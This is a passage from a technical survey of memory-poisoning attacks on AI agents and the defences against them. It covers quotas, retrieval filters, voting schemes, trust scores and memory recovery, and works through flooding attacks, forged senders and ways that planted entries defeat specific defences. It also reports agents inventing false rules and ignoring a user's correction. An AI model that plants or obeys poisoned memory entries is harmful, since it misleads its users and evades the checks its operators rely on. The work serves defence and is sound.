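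Neither limit controls which entries a search returns. An attacker with 50 entries written to match a question could fill all of its search results, leaving useful entries unread. A cap on results per source addresses this. If a search returns ten entries and at most two may come from any one outside source, one account can take only two places, whatever it has written, leaving the other eight open to genuine entries.

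The table compares these limits in the same example, with each applied on its own. It assumes that the attacker uses every allowance in full and that the planted entries in the last column match the question well.

| Attacker's accounts | Lifetime, 10 writes a day per account | Lifetime, 50 stored entries per account | Lifetime, half the store reserved | Planted results, at most two per account |
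|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 days | 95 days | 50 days | 2 of 10 |
| 5 | 17 days | 75 days | 50 days | 10 of 10 |
| 9 | 10 days | 55 days | 50 days | 10 of 10 |
| 19 | 5 days | 5 days | 50 days | 10 of 10 |

The cap on results is very effective against an attacker with one account but fails against one with five. Lowering it to one result per source would double the number of accounts an attacker needs, but the agent would also miss useful information when much of it comes from a single outside source. If a project manager emailed five facts needed to answer a question, the agent would get only one.

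### What counts as one source

All of these limits except the reserved half depend on knowing which entries come from the same attacker. In Das and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the From line of an email and can use free addresses and false display names, so creating nineteen new senders takes almost no money or effort. The attacker can't impersonate the user or alter messages that real contacts send. But the threat model doesn't rule out forging a new message in a contact's name, which would use up that contact's quota. Accounts that require an employer's approval or a payment are much harder to create in large numbers.

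Cryptographic keys can show which component wrote an entry. In *MemLineage* (2026), the program that runs the agent holds keys for the user, the agent, and any other agent or tool that may write to memory. These keys, like the signed entries in *SMSR*, make it harder for one writer to pose as another. But the email tool's key covers every sender whose messages the tool reads. To apply a quota to each sender, the system also has to record where the text came from and keep that record when the agent summarises several messages together.

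If each address counts as a separate source, an attacker can get a larger quota by opening more accounts. Grouping addresses prevents this but lets the attacker block other senders in the group. Suppose all unknown senders share an allowance of 10 entries a day. Useful entries already in the store then last 50 days, however many addresses the attacker has. But the attacker can use up the allowance every morning, and then the agent saves nothing from a genuine new customer. An attacker could also use up the agent's own quota if the system attributes everything the agent summarises to the agent.

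An attacker can also get around these limits by stealing an agent's identity. In its list of threats to AI agents, OWASP describes an attacker who finds a long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to impersonate a company's agent. If that agent has a large quota or a reserved share of the store, the attacker can use it to flood the store, which uses up the real agent's allowance.

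A reasonable arrangement would give each contact the system can authenticate a separate quota, make everyone else share a single quota, and reserve space for the owner. It would still reject some useful entries from strangers, but an attacker could not exceed the shared quota by opening more accounts.

### When entries expire

An expiry date limits how many planted entries can build up. If each of *m* accounts may write *q* entries a day and outsiders' entries expire after *T* days, those accounts can have at most *mqT* entries in the store at once. One account writing 10 a day can have 100 entries in the store if they expire after 10 days, and 300 if they expire after 30. In the earlier flooding example, a useful entry nearly always stayed in the top ten when there were 100 planted entries, but rarely when there were 300. A second account would double the number of planted entries.

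Applying the same expiry date to the owner's entries would also delete useful facts. The sample code in Y-Security's cheat sheet ignores entries more than 24 hours old, so an assistant that used it unchanged would forget Monday's backup instructions by Wednesday. Such a short lifetime suits temporary working notes but not a memory that should last for months.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* gives some idea of how losing old entries affects an assistant. With no attack and no defence, the assistant that used Gemini and kept only recent conversation failed completely at one of the seven kinds of task, presumably the one that required recalling facts after about a million tokens of other conversation.

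Expiry also fails if planted entries can be renewed. If the system renews an entry whenever a search returns it, an attacker can keep planted text in memory by writing it to match common questions. Evicting the least-used entries has the same weakness. Requiring an entry's original source to confirm it before renewal would avoid this, but attackers can confirm the entries they planted. It is safer to give outsiders' entries a fixed lifetime and let the owner keep individual entries permanently.

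### What OWASP specifies

OWASP's threat list deals with memory poisoning mainly through checks on content and access. It recommends validating what goes into memory, isolating sessions, authenticating access, looking for anomalies, and cleaning the memory regularly. It also recommends taking snapshots so that operators can investigate and roll back changes.

Quotas and rate limits appear under a different threat, resource overload, which means exhausting an agent's computing power, memory capacity or outside services. The suggested rate limit applies to task requests per agent session. Limiting requests is a poor substitute for limiting memory entries, because one request to summarise a long document could lead the agent to save dozens of entries. The cheat sheet is more specific about memory and recommends expiry dates, size limits, separation between users and cryptographic integrity checks.

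OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is open-source software that screens every read and write between an agent and its store. It checks for entries of unusual size, rapid changes, injected instructions, leaked secrets and changes to protected fields. A policy file determines whether the software allows, edits, quarantines or blocks an entry. OWASP's description of version 0.2.2 gives no numerical threshold for size or rate and mentions no quota per source, so the operator has to choose the limits.

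The sample policy in that description quarantines entries of unusual size, but it has no rule for rapid changes and allows entries by default. An operator who copied it unchanged would probably get no protection from a fast flood of ordinary-sized entries, even though the software has a detector for rapid changes.

To detect tampering, the software keeps SHA-256 fingerprints of fields that should never change, such as a user's ID. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes whenever the text does, so the check can reveal edits to a protected field made outside the software. It doesn't detect a flood, which only adds entries and leaves every fingerprint matching even after useful entries have disappeared from the search results. OWASP's roadmap planned protection for vector stores, which hold the embeddings that agents search, for a later version in the third quarter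 of 2026.

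## Consistency checks and retrieval filters, and the useful memories they block

Limits on writing to memory don't distinguish a true entry from a false one of the same length, so some planted text will get past them. When a search returns entries, software can still compare them with one another, check their signatures, or use a model to judge whether to trust them. Lin and colleagues found more work on defences at this stage than at any other in an entry's life. But these checks also block genuine entries, and an agent that needs a blocked entry is no better off than if an attacker had displaced it.

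### Comparing what each entry leads to

Some harmful entries look reasonable until a particular situation arises. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a note telling an email assistant to prioritise urgent-looking messages, which is sensible until a phishing email arrives. Their defence therefore examines what each entry would lead the agent to do:

1. The agent retrieves several entries for the query, four in the main tests.
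2. For each entry separately, the model explains how it bears on the query, then reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
3. The software scores how far each path diverges from the rest and drops any entry whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the path of each dropped entry in a second store, as a "lesson" about a mistake.
5. The agent makes a plan from the remaining entries. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it before acting.

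On EHRAgent, the health-records agent, this reduced the AgentPoison attack's success at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The paper's headline reduction of over 95% comes from figures like this one. Success at the attacker's final goal fell less, from 100% to 36% in two of the four combinations of model and retriever, and to 13% and 6% in the other two. On a question-answering agent, it fell by only 5 to 19 points. MINJA's success rate fell from about two-thirds to about a quarter.

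Wei and colleagues call the cost to ordinary work minimal. The table shows accuracy without an attack, before and after they added the defence.

| Model and retriever | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 63% → 77% | 83% → 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 52% → 66% | 63% → 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 71% → 77% | 77% → 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 60% → 54% | 49% → 39% |

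The health-records agent lost 10 to 12 points in two of the four cases, which is not minimal. A rival defence, which used a small classifier to screen entries one at a time, cut the same agent's accuracy from 83% to 19% in one case.

Comparing retrieved entries works only while most of them are genuine, and Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the store is malicious. Under that assumption, retrieving eight entries instead of two lowered the attack's final success rate from 42% to 4% and raised accuracy from 47% to 66%. In Piehl and colleagues' tests, where planted text made up as much as half of the store, retrieving more entries did not help. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard fails once an attacker has flooded the store with forged entries that agree with one another, because the genuine entries then look anomalous.

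An honest change can also look like an anomaly. Suppose three old entries list the backup for Monday and a new one lists it for Thursday. Because the new entry leads to a different conclusion, the software may drop it and record its reasoning as a mistake. An attacker who got three matching false entries retrieved could cause the software to treat a true entry the same way. The recorded mistake would stay in the second store after somebody deleted the false entries, and could keep turning the agent away from the right answer. Nobody appears to have tested this.

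A consistency check cannot test a fact that the agent has stored only once, because there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check when there is only one record, or when the model's output is still unreadable after a repair attempt. Both choices keep useful entries available, but the first also lets through a false entry that no other record contradicts, and the second may let through one garbled enough to make the output unreadable.

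### Why a vote among ten entries has a limit

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method in which the model answers the question several times, by default seeing one retrieved document each time, and software combines the answers. A planted document can influence only the answer the model gives when it sees that document. If one document out of ten makes the model refuse, for instance, the reply should lose only that one answer.

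For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the votes that the genuine documents give to the leading answer and the runner-up, and let *k*′ be the number of planted documents. The attacker cannot change the result if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

because even *k*′ extra votes for the runner-up would leave it behind. The table applies this to ten retrieved entries when all the planted ones give the same false answer. In the last column, only three genuine entries contain the answer, and the others lead the model to say that it doesn't know.

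| Planted entries | Right and wrong votes, every genuine entry has the answer | Right and wrong votes, three genuine entries have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–1 | 3–1 |
| 2 | 8–2 | 3–2 |
| 3 | 7–3 | 3–3 |
| 4 | 6–4 | 3–4 |
| 5 | 5–5 | 3–5 |
| 6 | 4–6 | 3–6 |

Even in the best case, the guarantee ends at five planted entries. The Black-Hole vectors, which took 65% to 81% of the retrieved places on HotpotQA, would usually exceed that limit. Redundancy among the true entries matters just as much. A web search may return ten pages that repeat the same fact, but an office assistant may have saved the backup day only once, so a single false entry would tie the vote.

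Free-text answers need a different rule, because "Thursday" and "It runs on Thursdays" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps those that appear in at least μ answers, and asks the model to answer again from the surviving keywords alone. For short answers, the setting is

$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

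where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". If only one entry has the answer, *n* is 1 and the keyword survives. But suppose an attacker adds five entries that name five other days. Now *n* is 6 and μ is 1.2, so the software discards every day that appears only once, including the right one. The attacker has made the fact unavailable without winning the vote. This follows from the published rule, though Xiang and colleagues report no such attack.

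They tested the method on web pages from Google Search, with ten pages per question and one of them planted. For 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, they could prove that the answer would be right whatever the planted page contained. Accuracy against actual attacks was higher than these guarantees. With Mistral 7B on questions about recent news, injected instructions cut accuracy to 5% without the defence, compared with 72% for the keyword version. On ordinary questions with short answers, the largest loss in accuracy was 7 points. As expected, the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten pages were planted.

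RobustRAG is also a poor fit for questions that require combining several entries, a problem Xiang and colleagues leave to future work. For example, if one entry contains the backup day and another contains the name of the person with the key, neither alone is enough to determine whom to call on the night of the backup.

### A guarantee for at most *t* planted entries

*SMSR* combines signatures with a vote over random samples. A server uses a secret key to sign each entry that arrives by the normal route, and searches ignore entries without a valid signature. Signing cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. It doesn't stop a hostile user who adds entries by the normal route, because the server signs those too.

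The vote is meant for that user. For each question, the software retrieves the *m* best signed entries, draws *k* of them at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common label. If the attacker planted *t* of the *m* entries, the probability that one draw avoids them all is

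$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The attacker needs at least three contaminated draws out of five, so the chance of success is at most

$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{\,5-i}$$

The table uses the paper's main settings, *m* = 20 and *k* = 5.

| Planted entries among the 20 | Chance that one draw includes any | Upper limit on the attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
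| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 72% | 86.0% |

With one planted entry, the measured success rate was 8.0%. In a smaller store of ten genuine entries, the rate was 37.8% with one planted entry and 92.7% with three.

So the guarantee is useful only if the system can keep *t* very small, and the signatures and the vote don't limit *t*. For that, the paper relies on write quotas and duplicate detection, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section. Under a cap of ten entries a day, a single account could exceed every value of *t* in the table on the first day. The system would also need to limit how many of one source's entries a search can return.

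#### The same arithmetic for a useful entry

Random draws leave out a single genuine entry as often as a single planted one. If only one of the 20 entries contains the backup day, it has the same 25% chance of being in each draw and the same 10.4% chance of being in at least three of the five. If it is in fewer than three, most runs would have to answer without it, and the user would probably get "I don't know".

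The paper's own measurement looks much better. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, which is probably a difference of one question, since the 80 such trials were spread over four configurations. The main test store had ten genuine entries, so by the same calculation an entry holding a unique fact would appear in a majority of draws only half the time. Since accuracy was still 85%, many of the test questions probably did not depend on a single entry.

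*SMSR* also counts a defence as successful in some cases where the user gets no answer. In an example from the paper, two of the five runs repeat the false answer and three say in different words that they don't know. A vote on exact wording would pick the false answer, since it is the only one that appears twice. A vote on labels picks "neither", which counts as a success. It is also doubtful that the labels would work in ordinary use, where nobody would supply the known right and false answers that came with each test question. A judge that could already recognise malicious answers would leave little need for a vote.

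Changing the secret key can do much more damage to availability. The paper recommends a new key every 30 to 90 days and acknowledges that each change invalidates all earlier memories. Unless the operator signs the old entries again, the defence effectively empties the store at each key change.

*SMSR* also compares its method with a simplified A-MemGuard, which answers once with memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against this version, less than half the rate against *SMSR*'s own method. The questions were about the policies of an invented company, which the model could not have known from training, so false answers from memory always differed from the model's guess. But answers based on true entries about those policies would differ from the guess too. The comparison doesn't report this version's accuracy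 on ordinary questions, and the version may have blocked many useful memories.

### A trust score that left the memory empty

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1 before storing it. The score depended on whether the agent's code was safe and relevant, whether its answer matched the known correct one, and whether the text resembled known attacks. Stored entries also lost trust with age, so a genuine entry could drop out of searches just by being old.

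They ran 101 poisoned queries against a health-records agent, with the same model serving as the agent and as the guard.

| Result | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score among those rejected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82, all with a score of 1.0 |
| Poisoned entries among those accepted | – | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected every entry, harmless ones as well as poisoned ones. This would count as a perfect defence on a measure based only on attacks, but it is an availability failure under Karunanidhi's classification.

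Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully. That would not have helped in the Gemini run, where 54 poisoned entries and 28 genuine ones all had the same perfect score. When the model changed, the same checks went from blocking every entry to accepting mostly poisoned ones. Deshmukh and Das similarly complain in *MemShield* that no existing defence offers a limit on false alarms that still holds after a change of model.

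Keeping the memory empty can also make later attacks easier. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but less than 7% when it started with six genuine entries, two of which concerned the patient whose records the attacker wanted to redirect. A filter that rejects genuine entries therefore leaves fewer of them to displace planted ones in the search results.

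### What four filters cost on ordinary conversations

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these defences with no attacker present. The agent used Mem0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to answer 255 questions about the first 150 turns of five LoCoMo conversations. Bhowmik ran each configuration three times and changed only the defence between configurations.

Sanitisation blocks text that contains stock phrases from known attacks. The provenance check blocks anything that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection prompts the model to judge whether each turn of the conversation looks suspicious before the agent extracts memories from it. The reranker prompts the model to judge whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question.

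| Defence | Change in accuracy, points | Extra tokens | Share of items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories judged |

None of the defences measurably lowered accuracy, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The gain from anomaly detection is probably not real. Blocking one turn changes what Mem0 extracts from later ones, and in one conversation accuracy changed by 9 points with the provenance check on, even though the check blocked nothing. The provenance result means little because LoCoMo doesn't record where text came from, and the check treated every turn as the user's.

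The reranker looks worse when judged by the memories it withheld. It removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of these removals, and the author settled four uncertain cases. Only two of the 50 had any justification in the text. Of the other 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question. For three of those 26, the agent answered correctly without the reranker and wrongly with it.

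If the same proportion held for all 169 removals, they would have made about ten of the 765 answers wrong, too few for this experiment to detect. The agent usually had nine other memories, and some may have repeated the missing fact. A removal would do more harm where each fact is stored only once.

The reranker probably made mistakes because it received each memory without the question or the conversation the memory came from. It also rechecked a memory every time a search returned it, and dropped each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. Anomaly detection ran only once, on the whole turn. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the original turn, which would use more tokens, but did not test this.

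Even that wouldn't help with every kind of planted text. *MemLineage* points out that when an agent summarises a hostile document, the result is a genuine summary in the agent's own words. A filter that reads only the stored text can't distinguish it from a harmless summary, so it must either let both through or block both.

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. However, the reranker's runs used a different model from the baseline, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. The same mistake can occur in studies that run a defence on one model and the comparison on another.

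### A sandbox that works by withholding recall

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences against an attack in which a document causes an agent to save a rule about forwarding emails to an outsider, then act on it in a later session. Filters on the user's messages did not check the document. Two filters on retrieved documents checked it but removed nothing in 360 runs each, although three frontier models identified the same document as malicious in a separate test.

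The defence that worked, Memory Sandbox, removes the tool that reads saved memories. The agent can still save memories and list their names. Across nine open models, the attack's success rate fell from 89% to 11%, and eight of the models never sent the email. The other five defences did much worse by this measure.

The test of ordinary usefulness could not have shown how much the sandbox reduces usefulness. It consisted of one session in which the agent had to draft a project email, with no earlier sessions to remember. Every model attempted the email in every run, with or without the sandbox, and any attempt counted, whatever the email contained. Leong states that the study did not measure usefulness on tasks that need recall. On such a task, the office assistant might see that it has a note called "backup day" but could not read "Thursday", so for most purposes it would be as if it had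 no memory.

In some runs with the attack, models expected to read a memory but couldn't. Qwen2.5 72B did not attempt the email in any of its 40 runs, because the listing tool directed it to call the reading tool, which was missing. Two other models invented plausible forwarding rules, each repeating its own rule in all 40 runs. These runs counted as safe because the invented rules did not contain the attacker's address. But an assistant that invents a backup day has still lost the use of its memory, and its user may not find out until the server is off.

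Withholding recall didn't always stop the attack either. Three models on Amazon's hosting service found the forwarding rule again in the document collection and sent the email to the attacker in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs.

Leong also tried a milder defence that lets the agent read a saved memory after software has removed forwarding instructions and unauthorised email addresses. On three models, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. But an address counts as authorised only if it appears in the user's current message, so a user who asked the agent to email Dana, whose address it saved last month, would presumably have to type the address again.

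### Which attacks the tests covered

Researchers have tested most of these defences only against attackers who want a specific result. The last column shows whether they also measured how much useful work the system could still do during the attack.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Useful work measured during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A-MemGuard | Targeted poisoning and misinformation | Only in a test with several agents, where task success rose from 80% to 95% |
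| RobustRAG | Targeted false answers and injected instructions | Yes |
| *SMSR* | Targeted false answers | No |
| Trust scoring | Redirecting one patient's records to another | No |
| Bhowmik's four filters | None | – |
| Memory Sandbox | Theft of a document by email | Only whether the agent attempted an email |

RobustRAG has the best evidence that it protects availability. Its guarantee is about the correctness of the answer, so it covers an attacker whose goal is any wrong answer or no answer at all. But the guarantee assumes a fixed number of planted documents, and it comes from work on web search, not agent memory.

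No defence in the table has been tested against the shuffled words, general denials or altered copies in ER-MIA. With one altered copy for every genuine entry, ten retrieved entries would include about five planted ones, enough to make voting fail. A comparison might easily reject a few copies of gibberish, but if the gibberish had led Mem0 to delete the original entry, as ER-MIA's results suggest, the original would no longer be available for comparison.

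### Checks that an attacker can make expensive

Several of these checks multiply the number of calls to a model. *SMSR* makes ten calls per question instead of one, five to answer and five to label the answers. A-MemGuard needs at least one extra piece of reasoning for every retrieved entry. RobustRAG produced ten separate answers but took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, because each call reads only one document.

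If a model screens entries before storage, the owner pays for every attempt, so an attacker can raise these costs even when the checks reject every entry. A limit on writes should therefore come before the model check and count rejected attempts.

The length of the planted text matters more when the check happens at retrieval. The reranker added only 3% to Bhowmik's token count, partly because Mem0's memories are short. If an attacker filled all ten places with 500-token entries, the reranker would read 5,000 tokens per question before the agent read any of them. Under *SMSR*, the five runs read 25 entries in total, compared with five for a single run, so with 500-token entries they would read 12,500 tokens instead of 2,500.

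The operator also has to decide what happens when the checking model times out or reaches its spending limit. One of Leong's document filters let the text through if its model failed to respond, while Bhowmik's software retried and then stopped the run. An attacker who overloads the check can disable it if unchecked entries are let through, or cut the agent off from its memory if they are blocked. A reasonable compromise would be to admit entries that carry the owner's signature and hold back the rest until the check is working again, so that during an overload the agent loses access only to what it learned from other people.

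## Cleaning and restoring a damaged memory

A ChatGPT user could remove the planted maintenance notice by deleting one saved memory, because the text was in only one place. Memory is harder to clean when an agent summarises, merges and shares what it stores. If the office assistant saves a false note that the backup has moved to Tuesday, the date may soon appear in a monthly summary and in a colleague's assistant too. Deleting the original note won't remove those copies or restore useful entries that a flood has already evicted.

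### Copies that survive a deletion

Deleted text can remain in transcripts, summaries and embeddings. Lin and colleagues also list shared stores, audit records and lessons that the agent drew from the deleted entry. The agent's current session may still contain the text in a working summary, an unfinished plan or cached model state, so an operator who cleans the database should also restart any running sessions.

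Such leftovers can keep performance low. In one study that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent repeatedly turned its experience into skills, and some of the skills it learned from were harmful. Removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. This second repair used perfect knowledge of how the skills were derived, which an operator would rarely have.

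Deleting everything derived from a bad entry can also destroy useful memories. LinEra, another system in the survey, records every source that was available to a model when it wrote a memory. Deleting any of those sources makes the memory unreadable. The table shows the effect of deleting 1% of turns from ten LoCoMo conversations.

| What the model summarised | Derived memories lost | F1 before | F1 after |
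|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

The 3.8% is about what chance predicts, since a group of four turns has a 3.9% chance of including a deleted one. If each summary covered a whole session, an attacker who got a sentence into most conversations could make the cleaning as harmful as the attack. The system could write new summaries from the remaining turns if it had kept them, but the F1 scores were measured before that step.

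Deletion works well when the operator knows which entry is bad and the entry has left no copies. *MemPoison* deleted the planted entry from the store, then ran the search and the model again. More than 90% of the responses that the entry had corrupted became clean at each of three difficulty levels.

### A correction that doesn't last

Correcting an agent in conversation may not change what it has stored. In *From Storage to Steering*, the attack made agents save a lasting preference for a risky tool over a safe one that did the same job. The user then asked in the conversation for the safe tools. On later tasks, the agents went back to the risky tool in 100% of trials. This happened with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on both agent frameworks tested. With clean or harmless memories, none of the agents did this.

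The agents relapsed because the software put the stored preference back into the prompt for each new task. The software also told them they could give that preference priority over their default guidelines. Removing this instruction barely weakened the basic attack, but those runs did not include the relapse test. In the paper's example, the user also never asked the agent to change the stored entry.

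The test was about tool choice, but a false note that the calendar is broken would probably persist in the same way unless the correction replaced or deleted it.

### From noticing the damage to testing the repair

A full recovery has six steps:

1. Notice the decline. The operator regularly asks questions with known answers, with the memory switched on and then off. If the memory no longer improves the answers, something is wrong with it.
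2. Stop writes, including automatic summaries. This prevents further planting and, in a full store, further eviction. The agent can still read its memory, and new facts can wait in a separate file. The operator also copies the damaged store, which may contain useful entries that exist nowhere else.
3. Find the affected entries from their provenance, along with everything the agent derived from them.
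4. Delete those entries, or roll the store back to an earlier state.
5. Rebuild the search index from the remaining text, and rewrite any summaries that drew on deleted entries. Computing new embeddings also removes vectors that an attacker inserted directly.
6. Test recall with the questions from the first step, then allow writes again.

Finding the affected entries is difficult if the agent has rewritten them, because they then look like its own notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that a note based on an untrusted web page should inherit the page's untrusted label, even if a trusted tool later repeats the text. The rule is meant to limit what such notes can make an agent do, but the labels would also help an operator find them.

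*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations in which each entry can carry a source. The paper reports that this provenance field helped most in recovering a poisoned store. A deletion request can select entries with a filter, so an operator would not have to list hundreds of planted entries individually. The format rejects deletion requests that specify neither entries nor a filter, which guards against accidentally wiping the store.

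According to Munirathinam, outside software can't delete an individual record from the memory system Cognee, because the public interface for adding records doesn't reveal the internal identifier Cognee gives each one.

*MemSecBench* tested whether agents could repair their own memory. It used 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. After planting false content, the researchers gave the agent the same neutral prompt in every case and did not tell it what counted as a successful repair. A repair succeeded only if the agent removed or neutralised the false content and kept every required good memory.

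Agents repaired their memory in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Switching from the agent software's built-in memory to another system changed the repair rate by as much as 41.3 percentage points. Each case involved only one piece of planted content, so the result doesn't show how well agents would clean up after a flooding attack.

Researchers paid little attention to recovery until recently. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. *MemSecBench* appeared a month later and reports some of these success rates.

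### A flood noticed after seven days

Suppose the 1,000-entry store from the earlier examples is full of useful entries when an attacker starts planting 190 entries a day. The store still gains 10 useful entries a day and evicts its oldest entries first. By the time the owner notices, seven days later, 1,400 new entries have arrived. The store has evicted all 1,000 original entries and the first 400 new ones, including 20 useful entries from the first two days. It now contains 950 planted entries and 50 useful ones.

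The owner has a backup from just before the flood. The table compares the choices.

| Repair | Original entries in the store | Useful entries from the past week | Planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Delete planted entries | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Restore the old backup | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore it, then add the week's surviving useful entries | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Also recover the week's evicted entries from a later backup | 930 | 70 | 0 |

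Deleting the planted entries requires reliable source labels, and here it leaves the store almost empty. Restoring the backup needs no labels but loses the week's useful entries. Restoring the backup and then adding those entries back works much better, although the owner again needs labels to tell the 50 useful entries from the 950 planted ones. The added entries replace the oldest ones, as they would have without an attack.

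Only a backup made during the flood can restore the 20 useful entries from the first two days. Any nightly backup from the second to the fifth night would contain all 20, mixed with planted entries.

How long the owner keeps backups also matters. If they keep them for only three days, the oldest one is from the end of the fourth day and contains just 200 of the original entries. If the store had no size limit, the owner would not need backups, because deleting the 1,330 planted entries would leave every useful one in place.

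### Requirements for provenance, rollback and forgetting

Lin and colleagues define all five of their governance requirements, which they call primitives, in terms that an auditor can test. Three of them bear directly on recovery: provenance visibility, rollbackability and verified forgetting. Provenance visibility means that an authorised auditor can trace every entry back to the events that first wrote it, through any summaries or merges in between. Rollbackability means that for each permitted recovery point *t*₀,

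$$L\big(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)\big) = P_t\big(L(M_{t_0})\big)$$

Here *M*<sub>t</sub> is the store at time *t*, and *L* is the part the agent can use. *P*<sub>t</sub> applies the current deletion and access rules to the old state. If a user had the assistant delete an address on Wednesday, restoring Monday's backup must not bring the address back.

Verified forgetting sets a limit on how often deleted content *X* can still come out:

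$$\Pr_{q \sim Q_X}\big[\text{the system exposes } X \text{ in response to } q\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The auditor chooses the test queries *Q*<sub>X</sub> and the limit ε beforehand. If 300 independent queries never expose the content, the auditor can be about 95% confident that such queries expose it less than 1% of the time. A copy may survive where a search through the agent's normal interface doesn't reach, so one benchmark in the survey, MemCut, also gives a model the surviving records directly and tests whether it can recover the content from them.

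In a selective repair, each requirement depends on the one before it. Provenance shows when the planted entries began to arrive, so the operator can choose a backup from before then and pick out the later entries worth keeping. The forgetting test has to follow the rollback, because an old backup can bring back deleted text. A full rollback is an exception because, as Lin and colleagues point out, restoring a snapshot of the whole store doesn't require a record of where each entry came from. But it can't undo anything the agent did outside the store, such as sending an email.

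An empty store would pass the forgetting test, so Lin and colleagues also test the agent on legitimate tasks that need memory. This is the most important test of a repair after an availability attack. The agent must reach a minimum score, which must be set higher than its score with the memory switched off.

### Lowering the weight of suspicious entries

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DREAM, a method meant to repair a memory store without source labels or backups. DREAM gives each entry a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and ranks entries by *w* times their cosine similarity to the query. It lowers a suspicious entry's weight until searches stop returning it, but keeps the entry in the store. The idea comes from research on how weak reminders can make people's unwanted memories fade.

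To find suspicious entries, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding *v*, which gives ṽ. It then calculates

$$R = \cos(\tilde v, v) + \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\cos(\tilde v, v) - \cos(\tilde v, \bar v)}{0.05}\right) + e^{\,2(\cos(\tilde v, v) - 1)}$$

where v̄ is the average embedding in the store and the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. An entry is suspicious if its *R* is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average.

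The table gives results with GPT-5.4-mini against AgentPoison, using the DPR retriever. The two health-records tasks use different hospital datasets, and StrategyQA consists of general-knowledge questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, A-MemGuard | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, eICU | 100% | 2% | 71% | 74% | 85% |
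| Health records, MIMIC-III | 100% | 0% | 55% | 54% | 62% |
| StrategyQA | 60% | 0% | 26% | 47% | 61% |

DREAM also reduced MINJA's success on the eICU task from 91% to 2%. It did less well on StrategyQA with another retriever, REALM, where its accuracy was 36.5% and a small text classifier's was 50.5%. The right settings differ between agents. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell from 61% to 32% when the setting that speeds up the decay of suspicious entries was raised from 15 to 25.

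The formula makes it unclear why the method works. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so apart from chance, the first and third terms depend only on an embedding's length. If a system scales all its embeddings to length 1, these terms can't distinguish good entries from bad ones. The middle term gives lower scores to entries near the centre of the store. This might catch some vectors planted there, as in the Black-Hole Attack, but it would also penalise genuine entries that many searches return.

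Liu and colleagues also tested DREAM with parts of the formula removed, and the results were erratic. On the eICU task, the attack succeeded 77% of the time without the third term, but only 2% of the time without both the first and third terms.

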